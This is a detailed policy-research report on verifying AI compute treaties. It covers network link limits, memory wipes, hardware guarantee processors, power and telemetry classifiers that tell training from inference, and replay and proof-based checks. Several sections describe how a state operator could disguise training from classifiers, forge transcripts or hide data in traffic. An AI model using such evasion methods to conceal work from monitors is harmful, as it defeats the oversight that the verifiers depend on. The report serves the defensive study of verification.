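These methods weaken the limit considerably for the trillion-parameter model. At four bytes per parameter, an uncompressed update is 4 terabytes. Compressing it 146-fold leaves about 27 gigabytes, which takes 46 minutes to send at 10 MB/s. If the racks exchange updates every 30 steps, they compute for five minutes and then wait 46 minutes. Training is then about ten times slower than normal, which a government might accept for a secret project.

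The evidence for such a small slowdown is weak at the scale of frontier models. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, and its developers trained only about 20 copies at once, whereas a large data center might have hundreds of racks. Copies that train on different data become less alike, and averaging them wastes some of the work. In Rahman's model, this is usually the largest loss, leaving 15 to 90 percent of the computation useful. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo matched ordinary training with up to eight copies. It adds that researchers have measured how well the models predict text much more than how well they perform tasks after fine-tuning.

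But the slowdown could be less than tenfold. If the racks exchanged updates every 300 steps, they would compute for 50 minutes at a time, long enough to send the previous update in the background. By Rahman's formula, the loss from waiting that long would be about 12 percent for a model with 250 billion parameters. Direct tests have used much smaller models. Scher and Thiergart cite one with 150 million parameters that did well with 500 steps between exchanges, and one with 1.1 billion that did worse with 500 than with 125.

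The best recent evidence on cost is Rahman's May 2026 simulation, in which reaching 10^25 FLOP over 100-megabit connections (12.5 MB/s) costs about three times as much as in a single cluster. His small sites train smaller models, so the result does not apply directly to full racks, but it suggests that a limit near 10 MB/s would make secret training more expensive without preventing it. Methods for training over slow connections are also still improving. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (June 2026) lets copies of a model exchange approximate updates, partly while they continue training, so they spend less time waiting.

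The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the exact limit. At Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second, the 27-gigabyte update would take about 61 hours. Training would be about 730 times slower with an exchange every 30 steps, or 73 times slower with one every 300. Ansari describes a much looser limit, from a US government request for comment, that would have allowed nearly 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorized group of chips. At that rate, the update would take under half a minute, and the limit would hardly slow such training.

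A developer could also give each group of chips a few layers of the model and send only the intermediate results between groups. Scher and Thiergart calculate that their limit would allow about 12.5 tokens per second. Even if better methods raised that a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than for Llama 3.1-405B.

### Wiping a rack's memory

Regular memory wipes would make a link limit harder to evade. The operator would erase the rack's memory and then reload an approved model over a fast connection. If the rack had been used for secret training, the wipe would erase the results. To continue the training, the developer would have to resend all the changes made since the approved model. These could be about as large as the model itself, and sending them at 10 MB/s could take 28 hours. If the rack were wiped every day, the transfer would never finish, unless the developer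 was changing only a small part of the model.

The verifier also needs proof that the memory is empty. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a method that Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has begun testing. The operator fills the memory with values calculated from a random number, leaving no room for anything else. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows a millisecond for each reply. The test computer's main processor could do about 41,000 of the calculations needed in that time, but working out a missing value would take at least 65,536. A correct reply that arrives on time therefore shows that the value was in memory.

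The firm tried the method on a small hobby computer and on a server with Nvidia H200s, then estimated how it would perform on Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a unit that slides into a rack, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping disks would take much longer. The firm's test drive started fast but averaged only about 160 MB/s, and at that speed, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage would take more than 24 hours. A daily wipe of working memory alone would take about 3 percent of the day, but including the disks would leave no time for work. samdorey suggests writing to several disks at once or moving storage out of the trays.

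A little memory can never be wiped, because the wiping program and the chip's drivers need somewhere to run. Amodo Design expects to keep this below about one gigabyte, far less than the 27-gigabyte update. An operator could also hide data in the data center's network switches and other devices, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe those.

### Installed chips, new chips and how ready they are

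A treaty signed soon would have to deal mostly with chips that already exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways to add these guarantees to chips, including software and firmware. Software is the quickest, and security features in recent chips can sign a record of what ran. This method can verify work, but it can't prevent violations because an owner can run different software. New firmware could enforce licenses on existing chips, but usually only if the manufacturer signs it.

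Engineers could also attach a guarantee processor to an existing server, for example by replacing the network card that handles its traffic with other servers. Amazon already uses its own network cards in some Nvidia systems. Scher and Thiergart think one retrofitted version could be ready for installation in less than two years. Building the mechanism into new chips would be more secure but take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

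| Mechanism | Works on installed chips? | Ansari's rating | AI expertise to run it | AI expertise to design it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Existing counters do, with weak security | Requires research and development | None | Needed to assign operations to models |
| Expiring licenses and remote disabling | Possibly, with the manufacturer's firmware | Near-term for licenses using existing security features; otherwise requires research and development | None to check a license; renewal may need it | Little |
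| Link limits | Yes, through network equipment | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | None | Needed to set the speed and keep it up to date |
| Guarantee processor | Possibly, as an added device | Requires research and development | Depends on the rule | Needed for all but the simplest rules |
| Memory wiping | Yes, but slow with disks | Not rated | None | None |

In April 2026, Ansari concluded that the mechanisms treaties most needed were also the least mature, most clearly metering, hardware off-switches and guarantee processors. Physical inspection is an exception. Ansari rates it as both ready now and well suited to a treaty, so what is missing is mechanisms that could partly replace inspectors. Ansari based the ratings on published work, without formally surveying experts, and notes that secret projects may have gone further.

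Governments may have little time to get new features into chips, because they can require them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036. Developing the mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough data centers would take another four years. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034.

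### Tampering by the owner

The inspected party keeps the chip in its own building and can attack it there. Companies would mostly look for weaknesses in the firmware. Better-equipped attackers could use voltage glitching, which disturbs the chip's power supply while the chip checks a signature, so that it accepts a false one. A state could open the chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits. It could also extract the secret key and use it to fake readings, locations and licensed chips. Ansari doubts that even a state could alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a weakness secretly added at the factory, which would affect every chip.

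The protection a chip needs depends on its role in the treaty. Petrie and Aarne think visible evidence of tampering, which seals and cameras can provide, is enough for verifying past use. Such evidence would not stop a state that had decided to leave the treaty openly, because it would no longer care what inspectors found. A license or training limit can bind such a state only if the chip destroys itself before anyone can remove the mechanism.

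Few devices offer that much protection. Petrie and Aarne found only four on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for security hardware, all of them for cryptography. They know of no public report that anyone has broken one, although someone did break an older IBM model. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes one effort to find weaknesses before states rely on such mechanisms, in which a government-funded team attacks racks of H100 servers run by the startup Lucid Computing. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

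### Hidden access by the maker or the verifier

The inspected party also has reason to distrust a guarantee processor. The processor reads everything its chip sends and receives, so a hidden flaw could give a rival the inspected party's AI secrets or a way to shut down its data centers. China has already complained about possible backdoors in Nvidia's H20, a chip with no treaty mechanism.

Petrie and Aarne would publish the guarantee processor's design so that each side could check randomly chosen chips against it. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that one compromised processor could not determine the result. To prevent remote sabotage, the part that destroys the chip after tampering would have no connection through which anyone could trigger it. Buyers would still have to trust the AI chip, whose design the manufacturer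 keeps secret, although the guarantee processor could check the data the AI chip sends.

Inspecting the design cannot remove the power held by whoever issues licenses. If any one government's signature were enough, a cheating government could license its own chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from all or most of a group of governments. But in a treaty between only the United States and China, a majority means both, so either could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. As a partial remedy, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting unlicensed chips keep doing a few things forever, such as working in very small clusters or running approved models. But it would be difficult to force owners to update these permissions, so a loophole in them might be permanent.

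## Can power and telemetry readings tell training from inference?

Licenses and slow network links limit what a chip can do. Many treaties would let operators run inference at full speed and forbid only training, so inspectors would need to know which one the chips are doing. Researchers have tested whether inspectors could learn this through workload classification, which uses telemetry, or readings of a chip's physical state such as its power draw, temperature and memory use. States might accept this more readily than other workload checks because the readings contain no code, data or weights.

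### Why training leaves a different trace

During inference, a chip runs only the forward pass, which computes the model's output from its input. During training, the chip also runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust each weight, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much energy per token as inference.

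An inspector reading a power meter doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed, so the timing of changes in power is often more useful than total power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the weight update is the easiest part of training to recognize. During the update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power briefly drops. When many chips train one model, they also pause together to exchange results, which makes the whole group's power draw rise and fall about once a second.

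Inference also has phases. The chip first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates the answer token by token, which depends more on memory speed. But requests arrive at irregular times and overlap, so a busy chatbot service usually has no steady rhythm.

A snapshot of a chip's activity is not enough to tell training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 workloads other than training, most of them inference with different models and settings. In 101 of them (35 percent), the ratio of calculation to memory traffic was within the range for training. Inspectors therefore need readings over at least several seconds.

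### Three experiments

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded these readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In nearly half of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

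The researchers summarized each half-minute of readings in 166 statistics and used these to build a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics, then votes on whether the readings came from training. On runs held back for testing, the forest was right 98.2 percent of the time. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

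Gargiulo and Kulp took readings from outside the chip by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at about ten million readings per second, covering 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so inspectors might manage with much simpler equipment.

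Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may miss training disguised in a way the examples don't cover. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, modeled only the permitted work. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the chip doing it. Software then scores each later five-second window by how much it differs from those recordings. In Kimpson's test, the declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

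Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. Kimpson's detection method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also ran the method continuously on recordings in which bursts of training lasting five seconds to four minutes alternated with declared inference. It detected all 188 bursts that counted in the test, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

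| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | The chip's own sensors | Probe on the power cables | Probe on the power cables |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models, at most eight GPUs at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Examples used to build the model | Training, inference and other work | Training, inference and other work | Permitted work only |
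| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of prohibited windows flagged |
| What a flag means | Training | Training | Undeclared work |

An alarm from Kimpson's method is weaker evidence of a violation. Undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8 percent of the time. The method also flagged a training run that discarded every weight update and so never changed the model. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, much as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly in a plant's records.

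### How well can an operator disguise training?

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ways to disguise training, tested them on the current classifier, and then retrained it with the new examples. Some disguises slowed the chip down or used less memory, some imitated other kinds of work, and some mixed training with inference. A classifier built only from ordinary work caught none of the training under one disguise and less than 20 percent under several others. After retraining, it caught every disguise included in its examples.

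A real cheater would probably use a disguise that inspectors had not seen. To simulate this, the researchers left each of their 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on the missing family. The average detection rate was 95.2 percent for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp misquote this average as 98.2 percent, which is the accuracy for the whole collection.

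In the last round, the researchers designed disguises for training with full knowledge of how the previous round's classifier worked. That classifier caught as little as 6 percent of the disguised training. The retrained classifier caught only 43 to 87 percent when it had not seen the particular disguise.

A state accused of secret training will want to examine the classifier that flagged its work, but the state can use what it learns to evade detection. The treaty parties could publish the method and keep the current version of the classifier secret. They would then need other evidence before declaring a violation, such as the result of rerunning the flagged work.

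The hardest disguise to detect in the two studies of labeled examples changes only a small part of the model and hides the brief updates among a lot of inference. When Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had not been trained on this disguise, it detected 48 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the language model. Adding a check for the dip in power during the weight update raised detection to at least 98 percent. Kimpson did not test this disguise or an operator who adapts to the detector.

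Disguising training also slows it down, by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At 69 percent, a run takes more than three times as long, so the cheater needs more than three times as many hidden chip-hours and inspectors have more time to notice.

Large runs appear harder to disguise than small ones. In held-out tests, Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, partly because the GPUs have to exchange so much data. They conclude that those trying to detect training have the advantage over those trying to disguise it. But they wrote all their disguises with standard AI software and did not test reprogramming the chip's calculations at a lower level. A government hiding a large project could afford engineers to try that.

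Rahman and Tajdari also argue that a cheater cannot avoid the extra energy the backward pass uses. This is true for a given number of tokens on a given setup, but an operator can change how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work this could hide on Nvidia A100s if the verifier knew only the power draw.

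In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule the researchers built to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. With the strictest added conditions, including rerunning the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent. Power readings are therefore more useful for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing than for measuring the amount.

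### False alarms across a data center

Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of monitoring a single chip. At the same rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took an inspector ten minutes to resolve, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty day and night.

The real number could be much higher or lower. The one alarm came during 8.35 hours in which the chip was idle. Inspectors most need to know the rate during inference, because most chips in a working data center would not be idle. Kimpson's test included less than half an hour of declared inference and raised no alarms in that time, which is statistically consistent with any rate up to about 6.3 alarms per hour. At that upper rate, 100,000 chips running inference would raise 630,000 alarms an hour.

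Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate creates the same problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are secretly training. In any half-minute, the classifier would flag about 989 of them, but it would also flag about 3,000 of the 99,000 that are not, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. An operator could set the threshold higher to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

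Inspectors could get much better results by grouping alarms, since any training run large enough to matter would use many chips for a long time. For example, they could respond only when at least 15 chips in a 72-chip rack raised a flag in the same half-minute. An honest rack would average about two flags. If errors on different chips were independent, the whole site would have about six false rack alarms a year. A rack training in disguise would still average 31 flags if the disguise worked on 57 percent of its chips, so inspectors would almost certainly catch it.

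However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Chips in the same rack often run the same model, so a classifier that mistakes that work for training on one chip will probably do so on all of them. Kimpson found an example when testing two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Grouping chips would make the first classifier's error look more convincing, because the classifier would flag whole racks at once.

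Inspectors can also combine evidence from many chips by metering the whole site's power. When chips train in step, their rises and falls in power add up, while unrelated variations partly cancel out. With 10,000 chips, the combined rhythm is 10,000 times as strong as one chip's, but independent variations grow only about a hundredfold. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

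A false-alarm rate of 1 percent still means about three false alarms a day at each site, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. The researchers therefore had the program accumulate evidence over many periods before raising an alarm. It then raised false alarms on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The strongest disguise they found was to make the run's rhythm irregular, and the program still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small training test, this disguise required 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model.

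These results come from simulated power readings, and the researchers had no measurements from a real data center to check their model of inference against. Some permitted work, such as running a large batch of test questions through a model, also has a regular rhythm. Batteries that smooth a data center's power draw could remove the rhythm from the meter's readings, and an operator might install them simply to protect the grid. Inspectors would then have to place the meter between the batteries and the chips.

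Nobody has shown that this works on a real cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, while a frontier training run uses many thousands. Their classifier was at least 99 percent accurate on undisguised work when tested on GPU models that they had left out of its training data. That is encouraging for future chips, but all nine models came from Nvidia, and the newest was a Blackwell. A treaty would also have to cover chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei, as well as Nvidia's future chips.

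### Readings the owner cannot forge

Even an accurate classifier is useless if its readings are false. Software on the operator's own computers collects the telemetry, so a dishonest operator could invent the readings, or train on the chip while replaying readings recorded during honest inference. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use.

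If a company suspected of cheating rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider controls the telemetry and could start using a classifier now. If the company owns the data center, Rahman and Tajdari say that inspectors need a protected path from the sensors to the monitoring software, a signature on every reading, and proof that the software is the approved version. A guarantee processor could provide these, but no such processor is ready yet.

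An external probe does not rely on the chip's software. The verifier can own it, seal it and choose its design, but must first gain access to the power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably also have to stay on site. Putting a probe on every GPU at a 100,000-GPU site would mean installing and guarding 100,000 probes. One probe might cover several GPUs, but Kimpson did not test this.

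Monfared and colleagues suggest a third approach that does not rely on the chip's sensors. The verifier sends the chip a difficult calculation and times the reply. If the chip is secretly busy, the answer comes late. They tested several calculations and found that other work on the same GPU measurably delayed the replies. The method can show that a chip is busy but cannot reliably show what it is doing, so it would be most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle.

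Kimpson's method is also vulnerable because the verifier has to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal. In one test, training made up only about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, yet the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms that might have revealed the fault. Leaving out some of the permitted work by mistake can be easier to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor signaled an alarm during 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time.

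Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. They should also spread the recordings over several days, since a short recording from one day led to false flags on 29 percent of text generation from other days. Afterward, they could test the monitor by openly running some training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. The test has to resemble the training they expect a cheater to hide, because the faulty monitor in Kimpson's experiment still recognized ordinary training.

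### What the check requires of the verifier

The classifiers in the three experiments have only 400 or 500 decision trees and can run on an ordinary computer, and none of the methods needs a frontier model. Recording Rahman and Tajdari's entire dataset took about 117 GPU-hours, or less than 15 hours on a server with eight GPUs.

Checks based on power and telemetry readings need people who understand machine learning, which puts them among the workload checks. For a classifier built from labeled examples, someone has to choose which models and training methods to include, run them on the same kinds of chip that operators use, and label the results. The verifier also needs engineers who can find ways to disguise a workload before a cheater does, and who can retrain the classifier when new chips or training methods appear. The verifier would need early access to new chips, because a classifier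 built only on some kinds of hardware can fail on others. When Rahman and Tajdari built one using readings from a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center chips often fell below 50 percent.

Kimpson's approach leaves more of this to the operator, who has to declare every kind of permitted work. The test covered one small model with 168 million parameters. A cloud company may run hundreds of models for thousands of customers, and Kimpson did not examine how the number of recordings would grow. The approach would suit a site limited to a few approved models much better than an ordinary cloud data center.

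### When inference is part of training

Reinforcement learning is making training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model's attempts at a task are themselves inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating these attempts took from about 70 percent to over 90 percent of the time for each training step. In the paper's own smaller test, it took 49 percent. Developers generate the attempts with the same software they use to serve customers.

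If the same chips alternate between attempts and weight updates, inspectors should still be able to recognize the updates. Kimpson's monitor detected bursts of training between periods of inference, although not in reinforcement learning. But developers often give the two jobs to different chips. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a run on 512 H200s, half for training and half for generating attempts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training servers and a larger group for inference. *RollArt* (2025) describes separate clusters with different chips, such as Nvidia's H800 for training and its H20 for generating attempts.

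A classifier applied to each chip in the Qwen-CUA run would correctly label 256 chips as training and 256 as inference. But the inference chips were generating attempts for the model to train on, so inspectors who counted only the chips labeled as training would miss half of the chip-hours that went into the training. In a run with nine chips generating attempts for every one that trained, they would miss 90 percent. Inspectors could still enforce a flat ban on training at the site with the training chips, but they could not enforce a cap on total training compute if it includes the compute used to generate attempts.

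The two groups have to communicate. The Qwen-CUA run made 1,000 weight updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes. Its model has 397 billion parameters, so a full copy takes about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Chips that generate attempts need new weights frequently, while those serving a finished model need them only when the operator changes the model. Inspectors could watch for these transfers and count both groups as one training run. A network limit of 10 megabytes per second would also interfere with training split this way, since sending a full copy would take about 11 hours. None of the three experiments tested this kind of split, and developers could reduce the traffic by compressing the transfers or updating less often.

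Even that distinction fails when a company trains a model on its answers to customers. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor improves its coding model with the output it produces for real users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The same calculation answers a customer and supplies training data, so no power reading can separate the two. To learn whether the output was later used for training, inspectors would have to examine the company's records and the data it sends to the training chips.

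Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for AI rules. For now, power and telemetry readings can help answer the narrower question of whether particular chips are computing weight updates. A treaty that also limits the inference used in training would need a rule for attributing that inference to a model, such as counting all inference whose output the developer keeps for training.

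## Can declared work be checked by rerunning samples of it?

Power readings can suggest that a chip is training a model, but they cannot show which model or resolve a dispute over a false alarm. Inspectors can get stronger evidence by having the operator declare what its chips did and then rerunning some of that work, which researchers call recomputation or replay. The same program with the same input should give the same output, so a different result means that the declaration was wrong or something malfunctioned.

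### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of checking AI agreements this way. In its design, each AI chip pauses at random moments while its firmware copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The timing is random so that the operator cannot load fake weights just before a copy. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip records a hash, a short code calculated from the copied data. Changing the data would change the hash, so the operator cannot substitute other weights later. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash.

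The operator also keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved along the way. When inspectors find a hash of weights on a chip, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Rerunning all of the training would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors pick a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, they start from the earlier checkpoint, train on the listed data and check whether the resulting weights are close to the later one. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used and what data went into it.

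Inspectors could check only a sample of chips, because a large run leaves hashes on many of them. Shavit assumed that each chip saves a copy about once every ten days, and that inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a run within a month of its end. For an owner with 100,000 chips, catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 771 chip inspections a year. The number of inspections is inversely proportional to the limit, so the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would take about 7,600. These figures are for runs that reach at least twice the limit.

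The main unsolved problem is that operators could forge the transcript. Shavit adapted the method from proof of learning, a way for developers to prove that they trained a model. Other researchers had already fooled the original version with false transcripts. Governments are harder to guard against because they know the true transcript and might use more compute on the forgery than on the secret run. Shavit suggests making the operator record a hash of the training data before the run starts, when nobody knows which weights the chips will copy. That is difficult in reinforcement learning because the model produces much of the data during the run. In April 2026, Ansari still rated transcript checks as needing research and development.

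Later work has made the samples smaller. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a model into blocks of neighboring layers and records hashes of what passes between them, so that someone can check a few layers over a few training steps. The system is meant for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model, so it has not been tested against a government trying to forge the records.

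### Recording traffic at the cable

Shavit's design needs secure firmware, which many installed chips lack, and a small cluster of computers that both sides trust to rerun the work. Rival states may never agree on such a cluster. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya therefore moves the recording from the chips to the data center's cables.

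Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot. A network tap, a device attached to the cable, copies the question going in and the answer coming out. The tap calculates a hash of each, signs the hashes and gives only those to the verifier. The operator stores the full records.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. The operator enters those records into an isolated evaluation facility, along with the model's weights and code. Equipment there confirms that the records match the hashes, reruns the model on the question and compares the new answer with the recorded one. The verifier receives only a report in an agreed format, which could be as short as "match" or "no match". Because the operator didn't know which records the verifier would pick, it had to keep every record accurate.

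*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out the taps in more detail, placing one on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. In the overall design, several simple processors from different supply chains calculate each hash, so that one corrupted device cannot decide the result. The equipment should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and should take weeks or months to install. It still needs guards or cameras, and inspectors who check the wiring.

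Cankaya and colleagues say that a tap at the edge of the cluster prevents the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out, since the trained weights would have to pass the tap and the operator would have to explain them. The tap doesn't stop the run itself, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to look for unexplained chip-hours.

A dishonest operator could also hide information in ordinary traffic. Chatbot services often send each token of an answer in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, while the token takes up only about two. The operator could encode a secret message in small variations in the wrapper unless the treaty fixed the wrapper's format. Users' questions are harder to standardize because people can write anything.

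### How many samples are enough?

A replay server can be much smaller than the data center it checks. If it has 1 percent of the data center's computing power, and each rerun takes ten times as much computing as the original because the server has to imitate another kind of chip, it can replay one computation in 1,000. A cheater would then get away with about 1,000 false computations, on average, before the verifier picks one. The chance that n false computations all escape is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 1,000, 5 percent for 3,000 and about one in 22,000 for 10,000.

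How much a cheater gains from 1,000 false computations depends on their size. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, a 10,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so 1,000 such answers total less than a millionth of the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's training limit. Hiding a 10^24 FLOP run would take more than a billion false answers, and replaying one computation in 1,000 would almost certainly catch the cheater. But if the operator could declare a month's work as one computation, replaying at the same rate would probably miss it. The treaty therefore has to limit the size of each declared computation.

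Cankaya points out that this favors the verifier as long as the cheater wants to remain in the treaty, because the cheater has to escape detection every time. However, a mismatch could also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so if one honest replay in a million failed, inspectors would have a few false alarms every day, and a cheater could claim that a real violation was one of them. The parties would need an agreed procedure for disclosing more evidence, step by step, until they could tell an error from cheating.

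### Making the work repeat exactly

AI computations don't always repeat exactly, because chips round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

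Chatbot services usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The same request can then produce slightly different numbers, and occasionally a different word. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the operator can use them to send hidden messages or to disguise software changes that free computing capacity for other work.

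*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference repeats exactly if the verifier knows the batch size, the hardware setup, the software versions, the weights and how the operator divided the model among chips. Most of these rarely change while a model is in use. The batch size does, but recording it adds only one whole number each time the model runs. The verifier can then require a replay to match exactly, with no allowance for rounding differences.

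Rounding is a bigger problem in training because small differences accumulate from one step to the next, so Shavit would accept a result close to the second checkpoint. Developers can also use software that keeps the calculations in a fixed order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reportedly puts the overhead at about 5 percent for its training runs, and DeepSeek describes its own as minimal. This overhead looks acceptable for a treaty, so exact repetition is probably less of an obstacle than secrecy.

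### Who should own the replay server?

If the verifier owns the replay server, inspectors can be sure which program it ran, and they can examine that program to see whether it trains a model. But the server would also handle the inspected party's weights, code and users' conversations. Physical isolation might limit any leak to about one kilobit per second, at less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but stealing a page of notes on a new training method would take only about 20 seconds.

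If the inspected party owns the server, it can keep its secrets, but the verifier cannot read the program. A match then doesn't rule out training, because a training step can also repeat exactly. The operator could declare a training step and pass the replay without faking the result.

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a way to tell training from inference without reading the program. The operator divides its work into separate pieces, and the treaty limits the size of each piece's input, output and computation. Every piece must start from the same frozen copy of the weights and code. Ordinary inference fits these limits easily because one user's answer doesn't depend on anyone else's, whereas each step of training depends on the weights that the previous step produced.

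A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, and a training run on a trillion tokens takes in a million times as much data. A developer could declare each training step separately, but would then have to feed in the current weights and the other numbers that training carries from step to step. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, these come to 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the prompt. Even if a developer could shrink this data 146-fold, as Covenant-72B's developers did with their updates, it would still be too large, at more than 30,000 times the size of the prompt.

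Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even if it used a training method designed to evade them. The limits would be harder to set for a site that handles video, because larger inputs and outputs would make cheating easier.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a similar approach without replay. It would divide a data center into small groups of chips, limit each group's outside traffic and assign users' requests to groups at random. A developer who had split a model among several groups could not choose which group received the next piece of work. The method avoids exposing secrets to a replay server, but it leaves the verifier without a record that a particular answer came from a particular model.

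### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a mathematical statement without revealing the information behind it. An operator could publish a hash of its weights and then prove that an answer came from running those weights on a given question. The verifier would check the proof with a short calculation and never see the weights, so there would be no need for a replay server that could leak them.

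Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original work. In one small test with tiny models, proving where a single token came from took more than a million times as long as generating it. The method may still be usable, because the verifier can ask for proofs of random samples after the work is done. If a data center set aside 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion.

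At that rate, a cheating operator could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught. The tokens would hold only a few gigabytes of hidden data. But a model also stores intermediate results for each token, and if the operator could falsify these too, the total could reach tens of terabytes, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model many times over. The verifier would therefore also have to limit the data leaving each rack.

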